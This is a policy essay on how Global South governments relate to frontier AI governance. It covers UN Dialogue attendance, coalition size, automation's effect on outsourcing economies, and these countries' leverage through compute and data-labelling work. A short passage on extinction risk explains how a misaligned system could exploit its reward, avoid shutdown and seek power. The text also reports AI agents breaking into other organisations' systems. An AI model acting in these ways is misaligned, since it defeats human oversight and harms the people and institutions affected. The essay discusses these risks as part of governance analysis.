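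Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives more than 170 countries. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* says all 193 member states convened, but it probably counts every state entitled to attend. Even the lowest figure is nearly six times the number of countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration.

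According to the Berliner Zeitung, Guterres said in November that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Chou-Lambert's remark in February. If more than 100 countries had already joined the summit discussions, at most 92 of the UN's 193 members could have been new in July. Guterres may have meant countries outside the seven initiatives in the 2024 count. In that case, 111 of those 118 countries came to Geneva, which would be a remarkable turnout.

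The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows the sessions on safety and human rights running at the same time. The two sessions the day before, on AI's opportunities and on the divide between countries, also overlapped. A ministry that could send only one person to the Dialogue therefore had to miss half of these sessions.

Geetha Raju, of the Center for Responsible AI in India, could not get a visa at short notice to travel to Geneva, where she was due to propose a system for reporting AI incidents. A colleague read her statement and added that access to such forums remained difficult for people from what he called the Third World.

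Guterres listed safety first among his four priorities for the Dialogue, but the organisers narrowed the safety session to interoperability, meaning ways to make different countries' rules and tests work together. Orembo notes that delegates therefore talked mostly about making national frameworks compatible, and less about what safety means. Three Global South delegations still raised the larger question, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session.

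Pakistan's delegate was the most direct, saying that a few states and companies set the standards for trustworthy AI through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice, so developing countries would get standards "exported rather than shared". He wanted the UN to develop safety norms with all nations as equals. He also argued that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess," so safety should include shared testing tools and expertise.

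Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister and a co-chair of the session, linked the problem to hardware, saying that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks people measure, which tests count and which languages those tests cover. In her words, "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." But she warned governments not to use national context as an excuse for systems that do not allow evidence to be compared. Before the 2027 meeting, she wanted shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages.

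South Africa's delegate spoke more mildly. Orembo writes that South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, but in the transcript, which may have gaps, the delegate credited the OECD's principles, the EU's AI Act and a Japanese-led code of conduct with creating a shared baseline, then asked for better coordinated and more inclusive governance. The delegate also warned that pursuing digital sovereignty, though legitimate, could leave countries with incompatible rules.

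None of the three delegates spoke of AI escaping human control. Costa Rica's minister came closest when she said that rules for AI agents must include "effective revocation", a way to withdraw an agent's permission to act. The delegates of four richer countries, Latvia, Lithuania, Japan and Australia, did not raise the subject either, and talked about trust, standards and human oversight. The lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report* told the session that keeping powerful agents under human control was an urgent problem, and that failures of risk management could become catastrophic.

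The Dialogue ended with a non-binding summary by its chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists AI's promise for development first among the areas of emerging agreement, followed by the persistent divides in computing power, data and skills. That order fits the written submissions, in which governments had put capacity-building first.

Some people want the Dialogue's next meeting, in New York in May 2027, to do more about frontier AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue produce a common framework for testing frontier models, with the Scientific Panel's help. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that the Panel's scientists and the diplomats still work on separate tracks. They want a formal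 channel between the two groups and a trust fund for governments and researchers who cannot afford to attend.

### Whether a seat changes a government's concern

A government excluded from international discussions on AI could be less concerned about extreme risk because its officials hear less about it. A technology adviser to the United Arab Emirates told the Geneva session that when a safety failure occurs in one country, nothing guarantees that regulators elsewhere will learn from it. Officials inside the safety network hear about failures from colleagues who test the models. But this can explain only part of the difference in concern, because the main scientific reports are public and a ministry without a seat can read them if its staff have time.

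Officials may also feel less responsible for an agreement that other people wrote. Sumaya Nur Adan made this argument in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for the research organisation GovAI shortly before the Bletchley summit. Adan describes early inclusion as diplomatic capital, because countries that feel valued at the start are more likely to stay committed. Diplomats who helped negotiate a text will also usually defend it at home.

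Suspicion is probably the strongest of the three mechanisms. If rich countries write rules that restrict the spread of AI, a poorer government may conclude that the stated danger is a pretext. Pakistan's complaints about exported standards and, later, about "gatekeeping" show this attitude. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that export controls and technological blockades make countries less able and less willing to join in safety governance. The conference is based in China, the main target of American chip controls, so it had a reason to stress this point, but it may still be right about how other governments react.

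Exclusion could also make governments more worried about AI, since people often fear a technology more when they have no say over it. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained in November that small states often have no voice in rules that affect them. According to the Berliner Zeitung, she concluded that Barbados should be able to switch off any AI system it buys.

India signed the Bletchley Declaration, nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chaired the Paris summit, so few Global South governments had heard more about frontier risk. When it was India's turn to set the agenda, it chose impact and access. Taking part gave India more influence over the discussion, but apparently did not persuade its government to put extreme risk first.

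France had dropped "safety" from the summit's title a year before India's summit, so the change did not begin with India or the Global South. Chesterman notes that by then Britain and the United States were renaming their safety institutes. India may have been following richer governments as much as acting on its own priorities.

At the next large meeting in the Global South, the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Between the New Delhi summit and this one, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. News of those incidents may have done more to change the agenda than the choice of host.

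Kenya's record is mixed too. It has had a seat since Bletchley, and in September 2026 it was among the first signatories of the call for control of frontier AI. This is weak evidence that inclusion led Kenya to sign, because South Africa, which has no seat in the institute network, was on the same list, and Kenya may have joined the network because its officials already cared about the subject. Membership has not led Thigo to adopt a narrow view of safety. In New Delhi he said safety must cover environmental harm, bias and misinformation as well as the technology itself.

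On this evidence, including governments in decisions on AI reduces their suspicion of safety rules, because they have fewer grounds to reject a rule as other countries' project. How large they think the danger is seems to depend more on what AI systems do than on whether they take part.

### Small groups or broad inclusion

Many policymakers in rich countries would rather begin with a small group, and Adan explains why. Fewer parties with similar interests can agree faster. Most of the risk comes from the few countries where companies build frontier AI, so agreement among those countries could remove much of it. A rule that starts in a small group can also spread. The EU's data protection law influenced legislation around the world, and more than 130 countries eventually agreed to a global minimum tax on companies that was first discussed in the OECD and G20.

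Adan replies that many more countries will eventually have the AI capabilities that only a few have today, because development gets cheaper, knowledge spreads and people put key resources online. For some dangers, the system fails if even one country is absent. For example, if one government fails to stop the publication of AI tools for designing biological weapons, people everywhere can download them.

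A defender of small groups could accept all this and still argue that it applies to a later stage. If the most dangerous systems appear first in American or Chinese data centres, the agreement that matters in the next few years needs only the United States and China to sign it. Waiting for 193 governments to agree could leave no limits in place when they are most needed.

Adan argues that early agreements are hard to reopen. Their founders may include features that make it hard for others to join later, for instance by treating the spread of technology mainly as a threat when poorer countries see it as their route to growth. Adan cites two failed treaties, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, as warnings about exclusion and the mistrust it causes.

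Those examples are weaker than they look, because both agreements failed mainly through opposition within rich countries, though excluded countries also resented them. The investment agreement collapsed in 1998 after France, which was taking part in the negotiations, withdrew. The European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting treaty in 2012 after large protests in Europe. The two cases are better evidence of the problems with secretive negotiations than of the problems with leaving governments out.

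Adan's 2023 prediction of rival coalitions, in which countries left out of Western forums might turn to China, has held up better. Abbasi's *Pakistan backs inclusive global AI governance at Shanghai conference* reports that in 2026 Pakistan became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Pakistan is a close ally of China and might have joined even if Western forums had included it. It also takes part in the UN talks, so a country can do both.

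The case for broad inclusion also rests on knowledge and fairness. Adan points out that Global South countries have faced AI problems that richer countries seldom see. Ee and Kraprayoon give an example from Southeast Asia, where a realistic estimate of how much AI helps cybercriminals would need to account for how the region's scam centres operate. The fairness argument is that these countries will live with the effects of frontier AI, so they should have some say in the rules. The need to decide quickly does not refute this argument, though it may sometimes outweigh it.

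If small groups are meant to bring together the countries that build frontier AI, the group should consist of the United States and China. The G7 and the safety institute network include Canada and France but leave out China. A group chosen for its members' shared values may still do useful work, but it cannot be justified on the grounds that its members control most of the risk. Thigo made a similar point in New Delhi when he said that the global north of AI was "two countries and a few companies", a description that excludes most of Europe.

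Chesterman would add that any list of governments leaves out the handful of companies that decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. A seat at the UN gives a government no vote on those decisions. Including more governments therefore cannot replace an agreement that binds those companies and the two governments with the most power over them.

How many countries should take part depends on the task. Two governments could limit the largest training runs, and adding 190 others to the negotiation would mostly slow it down. Reporting incidents, keeping dangerous biological tools off the internet and stopping companies from moving to places with weak rules all need many countries, because any gap weakens the whole system. A small group can also include other countries without making them full members. In 2026 France involved India, Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea in the G7's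 discussions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

A treaty can start with few members and become universal, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987, including the main producers of the harmful chemicals. Three years later the members agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and every UN member eventually joined. AI has no equivalent so far. The United States and China have not agreed to limits that others could join, and the closest parallel to the ozone fund is the one Guterres has proposed for AI capacity. The Bridgetown declaration named no donors for it.

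## The argument that poorer countries have more to lose

Governments that attend international meetings mainly to ask for technology might make other demands if they thought AI could hurt their countries more than rich ones. The fullest case for that view is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which the Canadian think tank CIGI published in December 2024. In it, Abungu and colleagues argue that poorer countries have long-standing weaknesses, such as frequent wars and unreliable courts, and that highly capable AI would make these weaknesses more dangerous. They describe six harms.

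| Harm | Existing weakness | What highly capable AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Exports that depend on cheap labour | Automation that lets rich countries bring the work home |
| Deadlier armed conflict | Frequent wars, often with foreign suppliers | Autonomous weapons, easier cyberattacks, new bioweapons |
| Lasting authoritarian rule | Recent dictatorships, weak courts and civil society | Cheap surveillance and forces that never refuse an order |
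| Manipulation | High trust in technology, less schooling | Persuasive systems that know a great deal about each user |
| Cultural subordination | Cultures with less global influence | Western norms inside tools that everyone uses |
| Mass death | None in particular | Systems that pursue goals harmful to people |

Abungu and colleagues present all six harms as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are. The economic harm has the most developed theory behind it, and there is now some evidence to check it against.

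### How automation could make cheap labour worth less

Many countries have grown richer by making clothes or answering phones for less than it would cost to hire workers in rich countries. If machines can do that work for even less, companies have less reason to send it abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* how this could make a whole country poorer even as the world gets richer.

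The loss comes through the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. If a country sells clothes and buys food, its terms of trade worsen when a shirt buys less rice. Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model in which the world combines capital, K, with unskilled labour, L, to produce output, Y:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Capital here includes machines and the skills of educated workers. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, so workers get the remaining 1 − α. The poorer country owns no capital and exports only goods made with unskilled labour. Its terms of trade therefore equal the wage:

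wage = (1 − α) × Y / L

Automation raises α, which has two opposite effects. Output rises, which tends to push wages up, but workers get a smaller share of it. For a small increase in α, the smaller share matters more, and wages fall, whenever

K / L < e^(1/(1−α))

As an illustration, suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 units of labour, 20 of them in the poorer country, and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5.

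| | Before automation | Soon after | After capital has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 132.0 | 141.4 | 189.5 |
| Wage | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Poorer country's income | 15.8 | 14.1 | 18.9 |

Soon after automation, the world is 7 per cent richer and the poorer country is 11 per cent poorer. The rest of the world gains more than six times what the poorer country loses, so it could compensate that country in full and still be better off. Within one country, a government could arrange this by taxing the winners, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do so across borders, and that governments mostly look after their own citizens.

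Workers do much better in the last column. Automation makes capital more profitable, so its owners invest more until the return drops back to its usual level. In the example, capital grows by about 80 per cent and wages end up 20 per cent higher than at the start. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that workers gain in the long run if labour is the only input that people can't accumulate and interest rates return to their old level. But if land or natural resources are also scarce, their owners may take the gains, and workers can lose permanently. Even a temporary loss could be disastrous for a textile-exporting country whose workers can barely afford food.

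Highly capable AI might differ from the automation in this example. If machines could do everything an unskilled worker does, nobody would pay the worker more than the machine costs, and Korinek and Stiglitz warn that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. In one version of the model, all the long-run gains then go to the owners of natural resources. Even a mineral exporter such as the Democratic Republic of Congo might not benefit, though. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) warns of the "resource curse", in which rulers live off mineral income and use it to buy support instead of developing the economy. AI could also reduce demand for some resources, which would hurt oil exporters just as automation hurts exporters of cheap labour.

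Korinek and Stiglitz don't treat any of this as certain. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of large labour-saving progress would justify preparing for it, and they think the chance is higher.

### What has happened to outsourced work

Abungu and colleagues expected online work such as IT services and telemarketing to be among the first work lost to AI. India and the Philippines are good places to check this prediction because they sell a lot of these services.

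India's IT services industry earns about $315 billion a year and employs nearly 6 million people. Singh (2026), in *The great IT reset*, reports that it added 445,000 jobs in the financial year to March 2022 but only 135,000 in the year to March 2026. Annual recruitment of new graduates has fallen from about 380,000 at its peak to 180,000. The comparison with 2022 probably exaggerates the effect of AI, since firms hired unusually fast after the pandemic. Business Standard's *Top 5 IT cos' net hiring down for FY26; uncertainties to continue* also cites conflict in West Asia and clients' uncertainty about the economy as reasons for weaker hiring.

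The five largest Indian IT firms' combined workforce fell by 6,981 in the year to March 2026, mainly because of cuts at Tata Consultancy Services. The firms added 16,055 people in the next six months, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). They employ more than a million people, so neither change is large.

Prices have come under pressure too. *Why IT services firms are loosening their purse strings amid AI shift* (Singh, 2026) reports that HCLTech, one of the five, expects AI to reduce the price of traditional services by 2 to 3 per cent a year. At 2.5 per cent a year, the same service would earn about 12 per cent less after five years. The research firm UnearthInsight estimates that AI has reduced the work needed on some contracts by 20 to 25 per cent, so a $100 job might now bring in $75 to $80.

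Lower contract values are not necessarily evidence of the worsening terms of trade that Korinek and Stiglitz predicted. If a contract needs a quarter less work and pays a quarter less, the price of an hour's work hasn't changed. The country loses only if the workers no longer needed end up in worse jobs, or if their search for work pushes wages down. Data on hourly rates and wages would test the theory better than contract values do.

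Some evidence points the other way. In October 2025 a World Bank economist said that India's computer services exports had grown by 30 per cent since ChatGPT appeared (Dhoot, 2025, *AI boosting services exports, says World Bank economist*). By September 2026, AI work brought in more than 10 per cent of revenue at both Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys (The Business Times, *India's IT sector grapples with uneven recovery*). Banks that adopt AI agents need them connected to their old systems, and Indian firms are selling that service.

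In the Philippines, outsourcing employs about 1.9 million people and accounts for more than 8 per cent of GDP. Employment grew by about 4 per cent in 2025, but in July 2026 the industry association cut its jobs target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million (Ammachchi 2026, *The Philippine Paradox*). At the low end, the industry would employ fewer people than it does now.

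The economist J.C. Punongbayan thinks the cut looks partly like a correction of ambitious expectations and doesn't by itself establish a shock to employment from AI. In *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, he calculates that reaching the old target would have required growth of about 9.6 per cent a year, compared with about 4 per cent for the top of the new range. The association also expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in 2028 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Either end of that forecast implies that revenue per worker will rise by 11 or 12 per cent in three years, which doesn't suggest that Filipino labour is losing its value, though an industry association has reasons to be optimistic.

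Philippine job totals may not include some losses, because employers can suspend workers for up to six months without formally dismissing them, a practice known as "floating status". Former employees of the American company TTEC allege that it did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Punongbayan adds that hiring might have been stronger without AI, and that American proposals to keep call-centre jobs in the United States could also slow hiring.

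Freelancers may be more exposed than employees, because a client can stop hiring them without ending a contract. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites earlier research on a leading freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual work. The figure is for the whole platform, so it doesn't show how much work Bangladesh lost.

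Few studies separate the effect of AI from other influences on hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) comes closest, with data on 4,509 firms that had staff in India. A year after firms reviewed contracts for AI coding tools, their technical hiring was about 6 per cent lower in India, and 3 per cent lower at home, than it would otherwise have been. But the estimate for India is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third. The study therefore gives no good evidence that firms are moving work into or out of India.

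So far, growth in outsourcing jobs has slowed, especially at entry level, but most of the jobs remain. This is milder than Abungu and colleagues feared, although they were writing mainly about systems more capable than those of 2024. Outsourcing contracts often last several years, so recent models may not have had their full effect yet.

The poorest countries have little outsourced work to lose, but they could lose a future opportunity to develop. The UN's group of least developed countries had only 0.6 per cent of the world's services exports in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Services emerge as the hidden engine of global trade*. Rethink Priorities argues that manufacturing has been the most reliable way for poor countries to catch up, and that this was becoming harder even before AI. Some economists hoped services would replace manufacturing, but AI is automating the simple tasks a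 country would start with. Although this loss wouldn't appear in any statistics, it could give a minister in Malawi more reason to worry than one in India.

### War, repression, manipulation and culture

One argument is that AI could worsen armed conflict, which is already common in poorer countries. Africa alone had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020. Abungu and colleagues think autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start, because leaders face less anger at home when they lose machines instead of soldiers. Small groups could mount attacks that once required an army. Automated systems could also make mistakes that set off a series of strikes and counterstrikes before anyone intervened.

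Abungu and colleagues respond to the common objection that armed groups in poor countries lack the knowledge and computing power to use such weapons. They argue that these groups can get the weapons from abroad. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have been accused of supplying drones and other weapons to the sides in Sudan's war, and smugglers can move commercial systems that fighters then adapt. Drones have also become much cheaper. The argument is convincing about access to weapons, but it doesn't settle whether wars would be deadlier overall, since better weapons could also help a government end an insurgency quickly.

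Abungu and colleagues argue that AI could also make dictatorships harder to remove. An autocrat needs people to watch opponents, censor the press and, in the end, shoot at crowds, and some of those people may refuse. AI agents could do the watching and censoring cheaply and without rest, and AI-controlled weapons would lack the conscience that might make a soldier refuse to fire. Rethink Priorities adds that rulers have often had to educate and bargain with their people because they needed them to work, and that automation would weaken that need.

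This is probably the most worrying of the five harms that depend on local weaknesses, because the victims could lose the means to reverse it. But the history is less one-sided than Abungu and colleagues suggest when they write that people who follow repressive leaders are "infinitely likely" to feel emboldened to act the same way. Only four Latin American countries were free of dictatorship in 1977, and most of the region later became democratic. A dictatorship in one country would also be a local catastrophe in Bostrom's scheme, not an existential one.

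Repression also requires AI that obeys a dictator's orders, whereas the mass-death scenario involves misaligned AI that doesn't obey. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge in passing that a dictator would have to be able to control the system. Both dangers can be real, at different times or with different systems, but a government shouldn't simply add them together.

The evidence on manipulation is weaker. Surveys have found more trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in rich countries, and Abungu and colleagues argue that people who trust AI will follow its suggestions more readily. They add that people with less education are more likely to believe false information. But their definition of the Global South excludes China, and the education studies they cite are about misinformation, not long conversations with a friendly chatbot. Their literacy figure for sub-Saharan Africa,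 66 per cent, comes from a safari company's charity. People who rarely use the internet are also harder to reach through a chatbot, at least for now.

On culture, Abungu and colleagues argue that models learn from an internet that over-represents the West, and that developers then train them further on people's ratings of answers, which reflect the raters' backgrounds. One study they cite found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than its predecessor, and linked the change to this further training. If governments and businesses everywhere use such systems, other cultures may have to live with the built-in values.

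Developers could train a model further on local data, but Abungu and colleagues doubt that this would change its basic values. They are probably too pessimistic, because anyone who can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model can probably also change its assumptions about marriage or religion. This would still take money and skilled people, which many countries lack. The harm is serious for the people affected, but far less severe than extinction.

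Their list also leaves out what poorer countries might gain. Neglected tropical diseases account for about 12 per cent of the world's disease burden but less than 1 per cent of research spending, and Rethink Priorities thinks AI could speed up the search for treatments. It also sees promise in better weather forecasts and drought-resistant crops, but concludes that damage to institutions and trade could outweigh these benefits. A poor country may have both more to lose and more to gain from AI than a rich one, so these five harms are not enough reason to avoid it.

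### Why extinction would need a separate argument

The danger that a misaligned AI would kill everyone doesn't depend on local conditions such as weak courts or cheap labour. Abungu and colleagues explain the danger in general terms. Developers can't fully specify what they want, so a system may learn to exploit the gap between its reward and their intentions. People who rate its answers may also reward bad behaviour by mistake. A capable system with the wrong goal could avoid shutdown, acquire resources and seek power, because these would help it achieve that goal.

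So poorer countries need some other reason for special concern, and Abungu and colleagues offer two. One is that mass deaths, though bad anywhere, are "particularly unjust" when they happen in the Global South because of technology that rich countries built and mainly benefit from.

That seems right as a moral judgement. Someone who dies because of another person's gamble has a complaint that the gambler doesn't have, especially if the gambler would have kept the winnings. But the complaint doesn't make the loss larger, since a Kenyan and a Californian would both lose their lives. The injustice gives Kenya a stronger claim to a say in the decision, which is useful in a negotiation, but it doesn't give the Kenyan government a reason to think the risk is worse for its citizens. Rich countries without frontier companies also have this claim to some extent. And compensation, the usual remedy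 for an injustice, would be impossible after extinction, so the complaint has to be made beforehand.

The other reason is the duty to future generations. Extinction would prevent those generations from existing, which Abungu and colleagues say conflicts with many Global South communities' traditions of caring for descendants. Their only example is a 1955 work on southern Africa. Such traditions may well be common, but people in rich countries care about their descendants too. The argument is probably more useful to advocates as an appeal to values people already hold than as proof that the Global South has a special stake.

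A more direct reason is that poorer countries tend to have younger populations. The median age in Africa is about 19, compared with more than 40 in Europe, so the average African would lose more years of life if humanity went extinct in the near future. This difference would hardly matter, though, to someone deciding whether extinction was worth preventing.

A country's weaknesses matter more if a catastrophe kills many people but not everyone. An engineered disease would probably do most damage where hospitals are few, and a collapse in trade would hurt most where people already struggle to afford food. "Mass death" covers these cases as well as extinction, and they support the paper's title better than extinction does.

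### Defences that arrive late

One response to AI misuse is societal resilience, which means accepting that some dangerous models will become available and preparing society to withstand them. A country might secure its power grid, stockpile medical supplies and train people to repair hacked systems. If those preparations were good enough, a company or government might decide it was safe to release a more powerful model.

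A model on the internet can reach every country at once, but many of the defences against it depend on working hospitals, clean water, skilled engineers and trusted institutions, which take decades to build. Officials in Washington may be able to call an AI company in an emergency, but officials in a small, poor state usually can't. Americans could therefore be reasonably safe from a model that remained very dangerous for people elsewhere, so American resilience alone wouldn't justify releasing it.

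The harm needn't be dramatic. Criminals with AI hacking tools might keep robbing a region's first digital bank until people gave up on it. A foreign company might later sell the region a secure system, leaving it dependent on that company for its money. A new and fragile democracy might face an insurgent group that produced propaganda in every local language. The government might lack the contacts to get it removed, and the public might not be used to spotting it.

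Some defences are easier to spread than this suggests. Most airports adopted similar security checks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One or two such simple measures might protect a country fairly well, but it is hard to think of one that would stop an engineered disease. Other defences are difficult to invent but easy to copy. If someone devised a reliable way to mark AI-generated images, everyone could use the software almost immediately. Security updates can also reach a phone in Kinshasa as quickly as one in Chicago, if the phone is new enough to receive them.

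Countries could also buy protection from foreign companies. This might work, but poorer governments would then depend on American or Chinese suppliers to protect them from technology that American or Chinese companies had released. Some governments would accept this dependence, as they already do for weapons and medicines.

Physical defences such as vaccines have the worst record of reaching poorer countries. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in Africa had received a full course. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply. If someone used AI to create a new disease, there would be little reason to expect vaccines to be distributed more fairly without a prior agreement.

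The delay would vary by country. India could probably build many of these defences itself, while the Democratic Republic of Congo would struggle. Places with few skilled computer users might also have fewer local people able to misuse a powerful model. But this would offer only limited protection, because attackers can work from abroad, as many ransomware gangs do, and easier-to-use AI tools would reduce the skill they need.

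### What a government could do at home

Abungu and colleagues doubt that a poorer country could protect itself with its own laws. If its government blocked a dangerous model, people could still use the model through a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. If the government tried to restrict the computers running the model, it might not know which data centre to target, and the data centre would often be abroad. They also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. The Philippine government's temporary block on the chatbot Grok suggests this is changing.

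Their pessimism fits some harms better than others. A legislature can forbid the police to use facial recognition, and a ministry can refuse to buy a model that handles local languages badly. But where the government itself is the threat, domestic law helps only if courts can enforce it against those in power, and foreign pressure or export limits may be needed. Economic losses fall between these cases. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend spending on education and infrastructure, which would create jobs, and they think digital records could make income easier to tax. But if the whole country gets poorer, the government has less to redistribute, so they also call for international rules on tax, competition and intellectual property.

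Loss of control is the clearest case for international action. Kenyan law can't stop a company in California from training a misaligned model, and borders offer no protection if the model escapes. Tombe and Kilungu, in *Priorities for Africa*, argue that global governance alone is insufficient and that African states need stronger national and regional responses. That is sound advice for dealing with AI's ordinary harms and limiting the damage after an attack, but such responses don't give those states any control over what companies build.

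Abungu and colleagues want national and regional rules that cover highly capable AI, and expert groups that study it specifically, because general concern about AI tends to overlook these systems. They also urge governments to form coalitions and press AI companies and Western governments to consider the effects on poorer countries while the systems are still being developed. How much that achieves depends on whether the companies and Western governments have reason to listen.

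## The argument that these governments have leverage

Pressing AI companies and Western governments to take more care works only if they have a reason to listen. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (December 2023), Abungu and colleagues argue that some Global South countries can give them that reason. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how the United States, China and Europe might govern dangerous AI, and seemed to assume that other countries would play a marginal part.

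The argument that these governments have leverage is based on four claims. Some Global South countries could host the computers used to train highly capable AI, some supply the human feedback that companies use in training, and some have developers who could adapt openly released models. Many of these countries have also shaped international rules before. The first three claims depend on how companies build AI, which has changed considerably since 2023.

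These three claims also conflate responsibility with leverage, meaning influence over how others build or govern frontier AI. If someone could train a dangerous model in India, the Indian government has a good reason to regulate. But that gives it leverage only if companies would find it costly to go elsewhere.

### Hosting the computers

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A company can use its own supercomputer or rent machines from a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon. Some of those machines are in colocation data centres, where an operator supplies power, cooling and network connections to several customers.

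The evidence on supercomputers comes from India, whose government had built 18 by 2023. The best of them for AI, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world, but it is slow for training the largest models. According to ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, one recent proposal would set the threshold for a high-risk model somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 arithmetic operations in training. AIRAWAT's advertised peak for AI work is about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so it would need nearly eight years to reach even the lower figure.

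India has since bought access to far more hardware through the IndiaAI Mission, which had about 38,000 chips available by late 2025. If they all matched Nvidia's H100, ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed and were in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 weeks. In practice, several companies hold the chips, and many researchers and start-ups share them.

On colocation, Abungu and colleagues cite an estimate that only 325 to 1,400 of the world's data centres were large enough to hold an AI supercomputer, which at the time required at least 10 megawatts of power. They suggest that Amazon's South African data centre is large enough because a 10-megawatt solar farm serves it. This is weak evidence, because a solar farm reaches its full output only in strong sun.

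The paper's broader prediction, that large data centres would spread, has held up well. In 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, a hundred times the paper's minimum. Johor, in southern Malaysia, has become a major data centre hub, and TikTok chose north-eastern Brazil for a large data centre project.

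Most of the world's computing capacity is still outside these countries. According to the UN panel's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together account for only 10 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* puts Africa's share of data centre capacity below 1 per cent and says that most of South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America relies on infrastructure abroad.

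A new data centre may also never train a frontier model, since companies need as many machines to run finished models for their users as to train them. OpenAI, an American company, trained GPT-4 in Iowa. Abungu and colleagues reply that training, unlike a live chatbot, doesn't need to happen near users, and that countries with valuable data might insist on local training. They were right that training can happen far away. Chinese companies have rented servers in Malaysia to train models, because American export rules restrict the chips they can import.

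The proposed policies are fairly cheap. A government could let developers use its supercomputers only if they report large training runs and pause when a model shows both dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment. It could also require private operators to report such runs and verify their customers' identities, as banks do. For American companies renting space, Abungu and colleagues suggest surprise inspections, heavy fines for failures to report, and close cooperation with American or international regulators. They concede that American law would probably remain the main control.

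A host government can demand more from a company after a data centre is built than before. Before construction, governments compete for the investment, and the company can choose the one that imposes the fewest conditions. Afterwards, the company has money in a building it can't move. But much of the cost of an AI data centre is in the chips, which wear out or become obsolete within several years, so a company that dislikes the new rules can put the next generation of chips somewhere else.

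### Rating a model's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to change how a model behaves. A company first trains a base model on a large amount of text. People then compare its answers to the same request and choose the better one. The company trains a second model to predict those choices and uses its scores as rewards while adjusting the first model.

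Companies often hire low-paid workers for this kind of job. Abungu and colleagues cite Sama, an American firm that worked for OpenAI and paid people in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Those workers mostly labelled violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could build a filter, a task related to RLHF but distinct from it. For one of its main RLHF studies, OpenAI hired 40 people, whose nationalities are unclear, through two international platforms. Anthropic used workers based in the United States for part of its own RLHF research.

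Governments could make data labelling more expensive by raising the minimum wage for it, requiring psychological support for workers and taxing the industry more heavily. Donors could make up for lost business with conditional aid and loans. Abungu and colleagues reason that companies don't want to release badly misaligned models, so making RLHF more expensive would make highly capable AI harder to build.

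Higher wages would cost AI companies too little to give these governments leverage. A thousand workers at $16 a day, working 250 days a year, cost $4 million. Tripling their pay would add $8 million, or about 0.001 per cent of what five American companies expected to invest in 2026. Abungu and colleagues accept that leading companies might pay the extra cost.

Making RLHF work more expensive could also make AI less safe. RLHF is one of the ways companies teach models to refuse harmful requests, and they might respond by doing less of it or replacing the workers with AI. Better pay and counselling would still be worth having for the sake of workers who read descriptions of abuse all day, whatever the effect on AI development.

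Since 2023, companies have relied less on this workforce. They use AI models to judge many answers, and in maths and programming they can often check answers automatically. They still pay people, but increasingly they want doctors, lawyers and experienced programmers. In 2024 the American company Scale AI closed its labelling platform Remotasks to workers in Kenya. The workers lost their income and frontier development carried on, which suggests Kenya had very little leverage.

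### Adapting open models

Anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and change how the model behaves. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples.

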